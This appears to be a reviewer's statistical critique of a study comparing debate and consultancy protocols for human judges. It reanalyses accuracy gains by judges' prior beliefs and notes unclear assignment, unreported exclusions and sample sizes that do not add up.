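The results by prior belief are enough to check one possible flaw. Despite the aim of balance, 60% of the consultancy judges began with a correct general belief, compared with 51% of the debate judges. Debate improved accuracy by 8.5 points among people with a correct belief and by 24.4 points among those with a mistaken one. With the consultancy group's mix of beliefs, the gain from debate would have been:

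0.60 × 8.5 + 0.40 × 24.4 = 14.9 points

That is close to the reported 16.3. Consultancy lowered accuracy slightly in both belief groups, so no mix of the two would have shown a gain. The imbalance therefore doesn't explain why debate did better.

The same figures give estimates for other populations. Accuracy after debate was 70.2% for people who began with a correct belief and 44.4% for the others. At those rates, a population in which 80% began with a correct belief would reach about 65%, and one in which 20% did would reach about 50%. These estimates are rough because each belief group had fewer than 50 people, and neither group's gain was significant on its own.

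The paper describes random assignment to subtopics but not to protocols, so debate and consultancy may have drawn on different people, perhaps at different times. It also doesn't report exclusions by condition, so readers can't tell whether the attention check removed more people from one protocol than from another. The voting results would be more convincing if a preregistered plan had specified how to form the groups and weight the votes.

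The numbers of judges don't quite add up either. The sample sizes for the five conditions total 493, not 507, and readers have to work out two of them from percentages. The gap of 14 is unlikely to change any conclusion. The researchers have published their data and code, so a reader could probably trace the missing judges, but could count the exclusions in each condition only if the files include the people who were left out.
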